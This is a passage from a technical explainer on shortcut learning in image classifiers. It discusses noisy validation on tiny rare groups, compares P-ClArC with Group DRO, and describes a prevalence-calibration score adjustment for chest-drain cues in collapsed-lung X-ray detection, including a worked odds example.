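For most of these methods, the engineer chooses settings by comparing results on validation images. Outside Follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that is right on half of a rare group will get both images right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such networks, about five would score 100% on that group, and the more settings an engineer tries, the more likely the best result is due to luck.

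For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, removing the cue's direction in the first layer scored best on the validation images, but removing it in the sixth layer was best on the much larger test set. Simpler methods with few settings, such as Group DRO, gave steadier results. For a group on which the network is right about half the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 35 percentage points with two images and 5 with a hundred. An engineer with few counterexamples may therefore do better to set some aside for validation than to train on nearly all of them.

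#### Adjusting the scores instead of the network

If the engineer can tell whether each new image contains the cue, a simpler repair is possible. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tried it on networks that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the image often indicates the diagnosis. In the training set, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others.

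The repair adjusts each patient's score as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

where $\pi_g$ is the disease rate in the patient's group and $\pi^*$ is a rate chosen for everyone. Suppose the rates are 75% with a drain and 25% without, and the common rate is 50%. A patient with a drain and a score of 75% drops to 50%, while one without a drain and a score of 50% rises to 75%, so their order reverses.

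Kina and Petersen measured the chance that an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one. The adjustment raised this chance from 0.23 to 0.73 when the ill patient had no drain and the healthy one did. In the opposite case, where relying on the drain had given the right answer, the chance fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The harmonic mean of the two results was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for DFR. The network must have learned something about the lungs themselves, since the adjustment only shifts the scores of patients with drains relative to those without. But the test used just 100 X-rays, 25 for each combination of illness and drain, and most of the drain labels came from another classifier.
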